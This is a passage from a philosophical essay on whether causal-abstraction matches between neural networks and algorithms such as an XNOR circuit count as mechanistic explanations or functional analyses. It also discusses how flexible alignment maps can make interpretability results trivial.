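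In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) takes the demand for components further. He argues that a system can follow an algorithm only if it has a suitable computational architecture, meaning organized computing components such as a processor and a memory. He places this architecture between Marr's levels of algorithm and hardware, and notes that Marr and Tomaso Poggio included such a level in 1976 before Marr left it out of his book. Applied to M*, this suggests that the match leaves the main question open. M* has an idle gate, so its architecture fits a single-step algorithm better than one that judges each pair and then compares.

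The components are decisive here. Neal Anderson and Piccinini proposed a "robust mapping account" in 2024, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. Its most important condition is that the physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state does. The warming rock fails this condition because its temperature reveals whether it is at the first 0 or the second. M* does not obviously fail, because its translation is one-to-one and D1 and D2 together are therefore exactly as informative as B1 and B2. Williams (2024) observes in *It takes two to make a view go right* that Anderson and Piccinini use the robust mapping account for artifacts but the mechanistic account for biology. A trained network is an artifact, but M* suggests that the mechanistic account still has something to add.

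### Whether a trained network qualifies

A trained network as a whole meets Piccinini's conditions fairly easily. In *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't*, Piccinini argues that many neural networks compute, some classically (an ordinary digital computer is a very large network of logic gates) and others non-classically, and that some do not compute at all.

Medium-independence is also only a minor obstacle. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley argues that one reading of the notion counts too many things as computing and the other excludes computation in brains. The second problem is much less pressing for an artificial network, because the activation h1 is a number that stays the same on any chip that runs the network correctly.

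Functions are harder to account for. Piccinini explains them as contributions to the goals of organisms. Artifacts have functions on this account because people use them for their own ends, so a network that sorts its owner's photographs has one. But nobody designed a trained network's first hidden layer to register whether two objects are equal, and its users may not know that it does.

Training might fill the gap. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) looks to the training process to settle what counts as success for a language model, much as natural selection can for an animal. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) argues that stochastic gradient descent is a form of cumulative selection on a network's weights, even though its changes to them are not random. If this is right, a hidden layer could have the function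 of registering sameness because the weights that make it do so lowered the error during training. A unit like D1 would get no function this way. Changing the weights that lead into it would leave the error the same, so gradient descent would not adjust them.

This is not quite Piccinini's view, since he bases functions on what a part can do now, not on its history. Training history also leaves some functions undetermined. The version of BERT that judged entailment passed the interchange test perfectly, yet it had stored the two words and not a judgement about them. Training favoured storing the words because doing so led to correct answers. That history does not determine whether the function of those activations is to register entailment or to keep the words available for a later step.

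The hand-built network has a pair of units for each of the first two gates, whereas in the trained network B1 and B2 are different sets of directions in the same layer. Piccinini can accept sets of directions as vehicles, because he allows simple representations, such as the signals of single neurons, to make up more complex ones that belong to a whole population. But then one component, the layer, performs the functions of both gates. The network is still a computing mechanism by his standards, though a perfect match after rotation does not show whether it has the architecture of the XNOR circuit.

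The mechanistic description may also be of limited help. *Physical Computation*, a review published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, grants that such descriptions help people design and build artificial computers, but doubts that they add much to computational models of the mind. Trained networks don't fit neatly into either case, since people build them without designing what happens inside.

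### Explaining without a definition of computation

Andrew Richmond thinks this search for a definition is unnecessary. In *How Computation Explains* (2022), Richmond asks why computational explanations of the brain have been so successful, and rejects the usual assumption that we must first know what makes a physical system a computer.

His alternative is that scientists have borrowed useful tools from another field. Engineers apply the equations of fluid dynamics to traffic jams without supposing that traffic is a fluid. Hospital teams have copied Formula 1 pit crews to improve how they hand patients over after surgery, and understanding why this helps doesn't require a theory of what a racing car is. Similarly, cognitive scientists needed a language for describing the causal structure inside the brain and concepts for asking how that structure produces behaviour, and computer science had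 both.

According to Richmond, the borrowed tools let a researcher ignore everything about a wire except whether its current is high or low, call these 1 and 0, and build more complex functions from there. Researchers can also use them to describe the route from input to output as an algorithm, as when models of colour vision add up the responses of different cone cells, weight the sums and then combine them. The tools also let researchers show how a few simple operations can make up complicated ones. They work best on systems that design or selection has shaped to turn inputs into suitable outputs, and a trained network fits that description well.

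*Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?* similarly recommends asking instead which computational descriptions best serve the purposes of science. It compares computation to counting, where the right number depends on what we are counting and why. Geiger and colleagues come close to this view when they tie the choice of permitted translations to what researchers want to explain.

Richmond writes about brains, and his argument changes slightly for neural networks, which are among the borrowed tools he lists. It is easier to justify saying that an artificial network computes than that a brain does. But his main point still applies, because a researcher can use the XNOR circuit as a model of a network, and judge it like any other scientific model, without a theory of what implementation is.

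This removes less of the dispute than it may seem to. Richmond wants more from a computational explanation than correct predictions. He quotes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's remark that we don't understand a magic trick just because we can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat. We want to know how it got there. He also says that whether a model fairly matches a brain depends on which of the brain's components have the right effects. By that standard, a researcher who offered the XNOR circuit as a model of M* would have to say which component plays B1's role, and D1 would not qualify because it has no effect on the answer.

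## Whether the result is a mechanistic explanation or a functional analysis

Philosophers of psychology have disagreed since the 1960s about whether an explanation must name the components that produce the behavior. Psychologists often explain what people can do by describing a series of mental steps, without knowing which parts of the brain carry them out. If such an explanation can be complete, then a researcher who matches the XNOR circuit to a network may have explained the network's answers even if no component corresponds to B1. If it can't, the circuit is only an outline of an explanation until someone finds the parts of the network that carry it out.

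### Explaining a capacity by simpler ones

Jerry Fodor (1965), in *Explanations in Psychology*, gives the example of a rat that has learned to press a bar when it is hungry. Its presses count as the same response whether it uses its left or right front paw, and whether it presses with three grams of force or six. A rat that has learned to run to the right in a maze may also swim to the right without further training. Psychologists group such movements by function, because grouping them by muscle contractions would hide what the rat has learned. The variable B1 groups the states of the hand-built network in a similar way, since it is 0 whether the hidden pair holds (1, 0) or (0, 1). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* says that by 1968 Fodor was contrasting functional explanations in psychology with mechanistic ones, which deal with parts and their lawlike interactions.

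Robert Cummins gave the standard account of this kind of explanation, which he called functional analysis. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, Cummins (2000) writes that psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as the ability to see depth or learn a language. A functional analysis breaks a capacity into less puzzling ones and shows that exercising these in an organized way amounts to exercising the original. A program or flow chart must be able to specify the organization. On an assembly line, for example, each station performs one simple task, and the stations make the finished product by working in the right order. In a circuit diagram, each symbol stands for any object with a certain capacity, whatever its material.

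In both examples, each step has its own part. Cummins notes that this is common in artifacts, because it makes faults easier to find and repair, but that many other systems don't have a separate part for each step. He therefore distinguishes functional analysis, which divides a capacity, from componential analysis, which divides the system that has the capacity.

Different analyses can fit the same capacity. Cummins imagines one machine that multiplies by the method children learn at school and another that multiplies by repeated addition. Both give the right products, but the second takes about twice as long to calculate 24 × N as 12 × N, and the first does not. Cummins calls this an incidental effect, because it is a by-product of how the machine multiplies. Such effects can help psychologists decide between two models, but they can also mislead, since someone could build a third machine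 that times its answers to imitate repeated addition.

A network with a fixed number of layers goes through the same number of steps on every input, so its timing reveals little about its algorithm, but its mistakes can reveal more. Suppose the hand-built network receives the input (200, 0, 1, 0). Neither pair matches, so the correct answer is "same". But p is 200 and q is 1, so the output is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, and the network classifies the input as "different". A network that tested each pair for exact equality would not make this mistake.

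In 2011, Piccinini and Craver distinguished three kinds of functional analysis. The psychological examples in this table come from a later discussion of their argument, *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*.

| Kind | What it cites | Example from psychology | The XNOR circuit used this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | Simpler capacities of the whole system | Following a recipe takes the abilities to read and to recognize ingredients | The network can judge each pair and compare the judgements |
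| Internal states | States such as beliefs and desires | Someone waved because she wanted to greet a friend and believed the friend would see her | The network answered "same" because it had registered two matching pairs |
| Boxes and arrows | Components, described only by what they do, and the information that flows between them | Recognizing a face involves a store of faces seen before | Two boxes each judge a pair and send the result to a third |

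### The mechanism sketch argument

A mechanism sketch, in Craver's sense, describes some of a mechanism's parts, activities or organization but leaves gaps. Piccinini and Craver argue that every functional analysis is a sketch:

1. A task analysis explains a capacity only if the system really performs the subtasks. Otherwise it is just one of many arbitrary ways to divide the capacity. For the system to perform a subtask, some component or configuration of components must be able to do it.
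2. Internal states must be states of something. If they help to explain a capacity, they are states of the system's components.
3. A diagram of boxes and arrows already describes components, though only by their functions. Not every structure can perform a given function, so the diagram limits what the components could be.
4. Anyone who offers a functional analysis is therefore committed to some claim about the system's structures and leaves the rest open. This makes the analysis a mechanism sketch.
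5. A sketch is an incomplete mechanistic explanation, and it becomes a full one once researchers fill in the structures.

Piccinini announced the paper in a blog post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, where he concluded that psychologists and neuroscientists describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

M*, the circuit with the idle gate, shows why the first step matters. It has no gate for judging the second pair. Because its answers are all correct, one could still analyse its capacity into judging the first pair, judging the second pair and comparing the results. Piccinini and Craver allow a configuration of components to perform a subtask, and D1 and D2 together carry the second judgement. But nothing in M* uses that judgement, so this analysis seems to divide the circuit's capacity arbitrarily.

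*The Distinctness Question* is sympathetic to the argument but restricts it to boxes and arrows. A task analysis ascribes simpler capacities to the whole system, while a mechanistic explanation ascribes capacities to its parts, so the two differ even if every subtask has a component that performs it. Internal states change with the circumstances, so they can explain why someone waved on one occasion but not a lasting ability. Likewise, "B1 and B2 were both 1" explains a single answer from a network, but to explain why the network can do the task at all, a researcher also needs the rules that set B1 and B2 on every other input.

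### When an omission is a gap

Mechanists do not count every omission as a gap in an explanation. If they did, no explanation would ever be finished. Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, quotes the mechanist Craver's remark that an ideally complete description of a mechanism would include too many factors to be useful for prediction or to teach anyone anything.

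Worth Boone and Piccinini developed this point in a 2016 paper on mechanistic abstraction. They argue that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves out detail, because a general phenomenon depends on only some of the components' causal powers and some of their organization. Abstraction picks out the relevant powers and organization. An abstract explanation can therefore be complete, unlike a sketch, which is missing relevant detail.

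Craver's example, which Barberis also reports, uses three kinds of pictures of the hippocampus. Santiago Ramón y Cajal drew particular specimens, showing the location and shape of their neurons. Textbook diagrams keep the main excitatory connections and drop the inhibitory neurons and supporting cells. Diagrams in computational models keep only what each region does and how the regions connect, so they could apply to a machine. Craver thinks each kind helps with explanation in a way the others do not, and that the abstract ones show regularities that are invisible in the detailed ones, although a surgeon would still want the detail.

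How well the evidence supports a model is a separate question. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011), by the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, sets out Craver's two scales. One runs from how-possibly models, which are guesses about how a system might work, to how-actually models, which describe how it does work. The other runs from sketches to complete models. A model can rank high on either scale and low on the other, so a very detailed model can still be a guess.

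Whether an omission is a gap depends on what someone wants to explain. The XNOR circuit does not record which of two unequal objects has the larger number. That omission is harmless when explaining why the network answered "same", because it would have given that answer either way. The circuit also omits the weight of 0.99, which is harmless for inputs of 0 and 1 but a serious gap when explaining why the network gets (200, 0, 1, 0) wrong.

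It is harder to say whether the explanation must identify the units. Suppose someone asks only why the network outputs "different" for (1, 0, 0, 0). According to the circuit, the reason is that the first pair does not match and the second does. A mechanist thinks this explanation is incomplete until we know which parts of the network registered the mismatch, while a defender of functional analysis thinks that identifying those parts would answer a further question.

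### The case for autonomous explanations

Weiskopf, a leading defender of functional analysis, argues in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* that psychologists can explain mental capacities adequately in their own terms, using categories that need not match the divisions neuroscientists find in the brain. He does not deny that the brain implements everything the mind does, or that evidence about the brain can help confirm a psychological model.

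His main example is Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, which people use to hold information in mind for a short time. One part of the model, the phonological loop, consists of a small store for sounds and a silent rehearsal process that refreshes it. Lists of similar-sounding words, such as "man, cat, map", are harder to remember than lists of different-sounding ones, but similarity of meaning has no such effect. If people read the words while repeating another word aloud, the effect of similar sounds disappears. The model explains this because rehearsal converts written words into sounds, and speaking aloud blocks rehearsal. Researchers can run all of these experiments without knowing where in the brain the loop is.

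Weiskopf thinks such models describe real causes even though they are not mechanistic. The parts of the loop are what the philosopher John Campbell calls control variables. Like a dial on a control panel, such a variable can be changed systematically, and the changes make large, specific differences to the outcome. B1 in the hand-built network fits this description well, since swapping the pair's values reliably switches the network's judgement about the first two objects. B1 in M* fits badly, because setting it means giving another gate a new rule.

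The parts of a cognitive model do not have to be in any particular place. A mechanistic explanation typically divides a system's function into simpler functions and locates each of them in some part of the system, but a cognitive model only needs to divide the function. Weiskopf compares cognitive models to models of the financial system, in which a central bank sets the rate at which other banks borrow. Economists can explain how this affects the economy without asking where the bank or the market is. The pattern of interactions among its participants holds such a system together.

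If "mechanism" requires parts with definite locations and shapes, many good cognitive models do not describe mechanisms. Piccinini and Craver avoid this result by allowing a component to be "so distributed and diffuse as to defy tidy structural description". Weiskopf replies that it is then hard to think of any complex physical system that is not a mechanism, so calling psychological explanations mechanistic adds little. Cognitive scientists already use the word loosely. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they often use it for a set of computational tasks that leads from a stimulus to a response, without explaining how the brain performs those tasks.

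The dilemma is less serious for artificial networks than for brains. A direction in a layer is distributed across units, but a researcher can specify it exactly by giving one number for each unit. Mechanists can therefore accept distributed components in these networks and still identify them precisely. But they must also accept that two components can occupy all the same units, as V1 and V2 do in the AND network, which stretches the ordinary idea of a part.

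Weiskopf also argues that more detail can mean two things. A psychologist can make a model more exact at its own level, for example by specifying what information passes along an arrow. Or researchers can go down a level and explain how each box works. A model that lacks the first kind of detail is sketchy, but psychologists can supply it without neuroscience. The second kind of detail explains something else. We can explain why a window broke by saying that a stone hit it, without also explaining the stone's molecular structure. If every explanation had to continue to lower levels, neuroscience would be as sketchy as psychology.

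Piccinini and Craver's best reply is that researchers need mechanistic details to tell correct functional analyses from incorrect ones. M* supports this, since no one could tell it from the XNOR circuit by its answers alone. Weiskopf can accept this because he separates the evidence for an explanation from its content. A detective may need a fingerprint to find out who broke a window, but the fingerprint is not part of why it broke. This distinction seems right, but it also means that a defender of autonomy has to admit that looking inside a system can refute a functional analysis that fits all its behaviour.

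Piccinini has since softened his position. According to a review of his book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he allows that a sketch can be somewhat explanatory and says that the explanation deepens when researchers identify the components and their organization. The reviewer asks why, then, anyone should discourage purely psychological theories. Once both sides agree that a functional analysis explains something and that mechanistic detail would explain more, they disagree mainly about whether the analysis is incomplete without that detail.

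Even then, some philosophers would distinguish the two kinds of explanation. *"Looking Up" and "Looking Down"* argues that explaining a thing by its place in a larger system and explaining it by its own make-up are projects with different aims. For the hidden pair, the first describes what the pair contributes to comparing two relations, and the second describes how h1 and h2 register a difference. A single diagram can show both, but knowing one is not the same as knowing the other.

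### Generality and precision

Piccinini and Craver say that functional analysis is a kind of mechanistic explanation, because both aim at the same ideals, but an unsatisfactory kind, because it lacks detail. Barberis argues that these claims conflict, since scientists who build models value generality as well as detail.

He relies on work by John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg, who showed that modellers have to trade precision against generality. A more precise description fits fewer models, and those models apply to fewer possible systems. For example, the compound eye of the horseshoe crab and the vertebrate retina differ greatly in their cells and wiring, but in both, active receptors suppress their neighbours, which explains why stripes can appear at the end of a gradient of brightness. A precise model of the crab's eye would not show what the two have in common.

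Mechanists can't claim both that functional analysis is always unsatisfactory and that it is a kind of mechanistic explanation. If they count generality as a virtue of explanations, then a functional analysis that gives up detail to gain generality may be a perfectly good explanation. If they don't, then functional analysis has an ideal that mechanistic explanation lacks, so it isn't a kind of mechanistic explanation.

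Mechanists can give up the claim that functional analyses are unsatisfactory. Craver's remarks about the hippocampus and Boone and Piccinini's account of abstraction both suggest this, and Barberis recommends it. Barberis's argument is therefore a good reason to accept abstract explanations, but it does little to show that they are not mechanistic.

The XNOR circuit has the kind of generality Barberis has in mind. It applies to both the hand-built network and the trained network whose variables are directions, whereas a list of weights describes only one of them. It also applies to M* after a translation. A mechanist would say the circuit is too general here, because it groups systems that reach their answers in different ways.

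### Intentions and norms

Whether functional analyses are sketches seems to depend on what psychologists do, but *The Distinctness Question* points out that Piccinini and Craver argue from how psychologists ought to support their theories. Even if psychologists ought to look for evidence about neural structures, it doesn't follow that their explanations are already about such structures. A better argument would show that psychologists have gradually replaced functional terms in their explanations with terms for parts of the brain.

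According to the paper, a diagram is a sketch only if the psychologist intends its boxes to refer to neural structures, even without knowing which ones. The wording cannot be the test, because many psychological diagrams contain no neural terms. A diagram meant to refer only to functional states is not a sketch. The thesis that functional analyses are sketches would then be better stated as the claim that there are only sketches and no functional analyses.

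Researchers who use causal abstraction state this intention. An alignment specifies which units or directions correspond to B1, so a researcher who proposes one is making a claim about the network's structure, while one who only infers the XNOR circuit from the network's answers is not. On this account, two people could draw the same circuit from the same evidence, and one would be offering a sketch and the other a functional analysis because their aims differ. The label therefore does not settle what the evidence supports.

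### Whether the task is independent of the mechanism

Aliya Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, defends a narrower version of the argument, then identifies a different way to resist it. On the narrower version, two explanations are of the same kind if they describe the same kind of dependence. Mechanistic explanations and functional analyses both describe how behaviour depends on events in a system's parts. They differ only in that functional analyses leave out which objects take part in those events.

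Critics say there are good reasons to leave the objects out, and Rumana agrees for two sorts of question. General questions are about a type of behaviour that many different structures could produce. Contrastive questions ask why one thing happened rather than another. Rumana takes an example of a contrastive question from Lawrence Shapiro's 2017 criticism of the sketch argument. In the 1960s, the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers, waited, then showed them a test number and asked whether it had been on the list. They took equally long to answer either way. If they had stopped searching as soon as they found a match, they would have been faster when the number was on the list. Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list every time. This explains why the response times were equal rather than different, and adding the neurons involved would not improve the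 explanation.

Rumana therefore limits the sketch argument to questions about a single event that ask for everything that made a difference to it. Researchers who test networks usually ask instead why a network answers "same" rather than "different". Interchange interventions are well suited to this question because they show what the answer would have been with another value of B1. By Rumana's standard, one can fully answer such a question by citing the XNOR circuit, without naming any units. Her exemption for general questions helps less, because it assumes that the structures vary. Units and weights vary across networks, but those of one trained network stay the same from run to run.

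Another way to resist the argument is to hold that tasks are independent of mechanisms. Sternberg's instructions determined which lever was correct, whatever went on inside the participants. If tasks are independent in this way, a functional analysis explains something that a mechanistic explanation does not, namely how a person's responses come to be correct. It does so by relating the structure of the task to the structure of the mechanism. For example, the test number either is or isn't on the list, and some stage of the participant's processing registers which.

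As part of this relation, Rumana requires a mapping f that preserves operations, so that f(x • y) = f(x) ∗ f(y). Combining two elements of the task and then mapping the result gives the same outcome as mapping them first and then combining the results. The equation for causal abstraction has the same form, although it maps a network to an algorithm. Rumana thinks that preserving operations is too weak a condition on its own, because any chain of five steps can be mapped onto any other chain of five. Rumana therefore also requires each stage of the mechanism to register the corresponding element of the task.

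But a task might instead be just what a mechanism does, or what it has the function of doing. If so, the functional analysis involves nothing beyond the mechanism, and the narrower sketch argument succeeds. Rumana favours the view that tasks are independent of mechanisms, but defends only the conditional claim that the dispute depends on whether they are. Many philosophers of science would find this independence hard to accept, because on her account tasks involve abstract things such as numbers, propositions and perhaps objective norms of accuracy.

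The independence of tasks is more plausible for artificial networks, at least in a modest sense. The people who train a network usually fix the correct answers before training begins, so they cannot depend on what the network later does. If h4 is stuck at 0, the hand-built network gets four inputs wrong by that standard, whatever algorithm it now implements.

An interchange intervention, however, tests whether the network agrees with the algorithm, not whether its answers are correct in this sense. Suppose the base input is (0, 0, 0, 0) and the researcher sets B1 to 0. The algorithm and the network both answer "different", although the correct answer for the base input is still "same". The test succeeds because the two agree. Their agreement shows how the network produces answers, but to explain why the answers are usually correct, the researcher also has to show that B1 registers whether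 the first two objects are equal. That relation is part of a functional analysis as Rumana understands it, and an interchange score does not measure it.

### Four kinds of result

Researchers can propose the same algorithm for a network based on very different evidence. The table shows what each kind of result provides and leaves out.

| Result | Filled in | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm inferred from behaviour alone | Steps that would produce the behaviour | Whether the network takes those steps, and which states carry the intermediate results |
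| An algorithm matched to sets of units | Which units carry each variable, and what happens to the answer when their values change | How the units get their values, and how later units use them |
| An algorithm matched to learned directions in a layer | Which layer carries each variable, and a way to change its value | How earlier layers set the direction and later layers respond to it, and any part that belongs to one variable alone |
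| A matched algorithm with the connecting weights traced | The route from the inputs through each variable to the answer | How training produced the weights, and how the chip computes with them |

An algorithm inferred from behaviour is a functional analysis in Cummins's sense, and usually a task analysis. Piccinini and Craver would call it a sketch, and on Craver's other scale it may be only a how-possibly model. Weiskopf would accept it as a full explanation if experiments showed that its steps were real, as Baddeley's did for the phonological loop. A reader of Piccinini's blog post defended task analysis on similar grounds, noting that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's analysis of how people solve number puzzles predicted their behaviour with about 90% accuracy, which would be a striking accident if the analysis explained nothing. For the task of the two pairs, though, all three algorithms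 described earlier give correct answers, so correct answers alone are very weak evidence for any one of them.

The camps disagree least when the match is to sets of units, as with the hidden pairs of the hand-built network. Mechanists would call the result a partly completed mechanistic explanation, since it locates a component for each of B1 and B2. It still leaves out the second hidden layer, so it is only a sketch for anyone who wants to know how the network compares p with q. Weiskopf would say that the circuit was already an explanation and that the match adds an account of how the network implements it. Someone who thinks a match shows only realization would say that the comparison shows that the pairs realize B1 and B2, and that the interventions on the network show that they are components.

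The match to learned directions is the hardest to classify. In the trained network that solves the task of the two pairs, B1 and B2 are different directions in the first layer. The result most resembles an analysis by internal states, because it explains the network's answer by two states of that layer. Piccinini and Craver require such states to belong to components. The whole layer could be that component, but this locates the two judgements no more precisely than saying that a memory is somewhere in the hippocampus. A mechanist who accepts distributed components could count each direction as a component. If a mechanist insists that each function have its own location, the result remains a functional analysis with unusually good evidence.

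Weiskopf's view fits this result best. The direction is a variable that researchers can change systematically, with specific effects on the answer, and it needs no units of its own. But he also requires the variable to belong to the system's real causal structure. Since M* passes a similar test with an idle gate, a perfect score after translation does not by itself show that the variable meets this requirement. Geiger and colleagues would say that the network implements the algorithm in either case and that the requirement concerns how useful the explanation is.

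Tracing the weights can settle much of this. In the AND network, the weights from each input point exactly along the direction for its variable. Changing the first input from 0 to 1 raises the output unit's total by 1.28, and changing the second raises it by 0.60. The network outputs "true" only if the total is above 1.8, so neither input is enough alone, but together they reach 1.88. This explains how the network computes AND with V1 and V2 as intermediate results, although neither has its own unit.

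Mechanists can call this a complete mechanistic explanation, at least of how the network gets from its inputs to its answer. It leaves out the chip, but Boone and Piccinini would count that as abstraction, because the answers do not depend on which chip runs the network. Weiskopf could agree that the explanation is mechanistic, but he would add that it explains how this network implements the algorithm, and that the algorithm also explains the answers of other networks.

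Tracing can also count against a match. Tracing M* would reveal the idle gate, even though the match after translation is perfect. Mechanists would conclude that the XNOR circuit is not even a sketch of how M* works, because filling in the missing structures would mean replacing the circuit with a different one.

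## How much freedom the map from network to algorithm may have

M* matches the XNOR circuit only if an alignment map may first mix the values of the circuit's two gates. Mechanists have a reason to forbid such mixing, because it can produce a variable that no part of the system carries. Someone who thinks a match shows only realization has no such reason, since they accept any function from the network's states to the algorithm's states. Geiger and colleagues expect to need some limit on the maps but leave open what it should be. The two views therefore first differ on how freely researchers may choose the map. With complete freedom, almost every match succeeds.

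### The older triviality arguments

Philosophers raised this problem long before anyone tested networks this way. Early theories held that a physical system implements a computation if someone can map the system's states to the computation's states so that the steps correspond. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, by this standard, almost anything implements any computation, because someone can label its successive states to fit, as with the warming rock's temperatures. John Searle argued in 1992 that, by the same standard, the wall behind him was running a word processor. Geiger and colleagues trace the idea further back, to Ian Hinckfuss.

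David Chalmers replied in the 1990s with the account that requires a separate physical part for each component of the computation, so that a state is a list of values rather than a single label. The parts must also affect one another as the computation's rules require, even in situations that never arise. An object with only a sequence of labelled states does not meet these requirements. Philosophers have generally assumed that such requirements block the triviality arguments.

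### Any algorithm for the task

Sutter and colleagues prove that triviality returns if the alignment map may be any invertible function. On their theorem, a network matches every algorithm for its task, on every interchange intervention, if five assumptions hold:

1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, as with all texts or all digital images of a given size.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
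3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption matters most. If a layer maps different inputs to different activations, its activations determine the input, and therefore any variable that an algorithm could compute from the input.

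The hand-built XNOR network violates this assumption. Its first hidden layer has activations (0, 0, 0, 0) on both the input (0, 0, 0, 0) and the input (1, 1, 0, 0). One candidate algorithm copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in one final step. When the base is (0, 0, 0, 0) and the source is (1, 1, 0, 0), the swap changes this variable from 0 to 1 and the algorithm's answer from "same" to "different". But the network's hidden activations are identical on the two inputs, so the swap changes nothing in the network, whatever the map. A network that discards information therefore fails to implement some algorithms even when any map is allowed.

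Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks usually produce different activations for different inputs. They prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights almost certainly does this. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

The AND network keeps its four input pairs distinct, so it can illustrate the proof. It outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. An odd algorithm for the same task sets V to 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal, then outputs "true" if the first input is 1 and V is 0. This algorithm is correct on all four pairs, although the network only forms weighted sums and never compares the two inputs.

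The map first gives new coordinates to the hidden vectors that real inputs produce, so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. For example, if we number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, their coordinates can be (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first coordinate represents V, with 1 and 4 meaning V = 0 and 2 and 3 meaning V = 1. The second, spare coordinate preserves the rest of the information about the input.

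A swap combines the first coordinate from the source with the second from the base. If the source is input 1 and the base is input 3, the result is (1, 3), which no input produces. Whoever builds the map can therefore send (1, 3) to any unused hidden vector, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

| Base | Source | Coordinates after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Hidden vector chosen | h1 + h2 |
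|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | true | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | true | (2, 1) | 3 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | false | (0, 1) | 1 |

There are twelve such combinations, and there are always enough suitable hidden vectors for them because each answer covers a whole region of the plane. The map can send all other points anywhere, as long as it stays invertible. The network then agrees with the odd algorithm on all 16 combinations of base and source. In a deeper network, the proof repeats these steps layer by layer.

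Choosing the hidden vectors in the table requires first working out the algorithm's answers. The network only distinguishes high sums from low ones, and the map computes the rest of the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe the general construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the old ones. Putnam's labels fit only what an object happened to do, whereas this match also gives the right result after every swap. But the theorem is narrower, since it covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network. Chalmers's demand for structured states blocks the argument if each value needs a separate part of the original network, which V lacks. If the map may supply the structure, V meets the demand because it has its own coordinate after translation.

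A mechanist can therefore treat the theorem as a reason to insist on parts, but can't count a perfect match under an unrestricted map as evidence for them. The theorem is less surprising to someone who thinks a match shows only realization. If realization means only that V cannot change unless the hidden layer does, then any layer whose activations differ for every input realizes every variable computable from those inputs.

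### Experiments with flexible maps

A proof that a map exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. They compared three kinds on the task of the two pairs, using a network with three layers of 16 units. One left the activations unchanged, so that each variable had to match a set of units. Another was essentially a rotation, as in distributed alignment search. The most flexible was a reversible neural network, which can compute complicated non-linear functions and can be run backwards exactly. They used up to 1.28 million swaps to fit a map and 10,000 new ones to test it.

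With rotations, the XNOR circuit fitted the third layer much less well than the first, as in the original experiment, but with the reversible network it fitted all three almost perfectly. The earlier evidence that the judgements about the pairs belong to the first layer therefore depends on the kind of map.

With the most complex map, an untrained network with random weights, which couldn't do the task, matched the circuit on over 80% of swaps, compared with about 50% for guessing. The test used new objects, so the map had not simply memorized its training examples. The map is a reversible network trained on many swaps, so it can presumably learn to compare objects by itself.

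Sutter and colleagues found the same with language models. In the indirect object identification task, for example, a sentence says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. They tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with the flexible map, all four sizes reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% before any training.

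Two further results qualify these scores. When the test sentences used names absent from the map's training examples, the random model no longer matched the algorithm, but the fully trained model still matched perfectly with the flexible map and fairly well with a rotation. The map also needed less complexity as the largest model learned. A reversible network of eight layers matched almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, while reversible networks of one or two layers reached a perfect match only later. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

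Sutter and colleagues are drawn to the idea that the simplest map that works is the one to trust, but they admit that they can't justify it formally. There is no agreed way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Researchers had the same debate about probes, since a complex probe can also learn a task by itself, and they never settled it.

An experiment with a known answer shows that testing on new inputs does not solve the whole problem either. The task uses three pairs of objects, and the correct output is "true" if the middle pair and at least one outer pair match. One algorithm checks, for each outer pair, whether both it and the middle pair match, and returns "true" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, and returns "true" if both checks succeed. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to carry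 the variables of one algorithm or the other in chosen units of the second layer.

With rotations, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly in that layer, while the rival algorithm scored about 0.75 in one case and 0.65 in the other. With the flexible map, the difference almost disappeared, even though the test objects were new. So a flexible map can hide a difference between mechanisms that the researchers had built in. This seems to be the paper's strongest evidence for a mechanist who wants to restrict the maps.

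The flexible map did not succeed for every algorithm. For the one that copies the first object, its accuracy stayed near 50% in the trained network, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if the assumptions hold. With only 1,000 training examples, the map fitted those examples with over 99% accuracy, but with the full set it could not get above 55% even on the training data. The network had kept the differences between objects but made them very small. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same two judgements were about 0.0003 apart, compared with about 0.015 for inputs whose judgements differed. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the reversible network probably lacked the capacity to separate such close inputs. In practice, even a generous limit on the map's complexity can exclude some algorithms.

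### Several algorithms in one small network

Even if these problems come from translation, requiring each variable to have its own set of units doesn't leave only one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR. It was small enough to search exhaustively.

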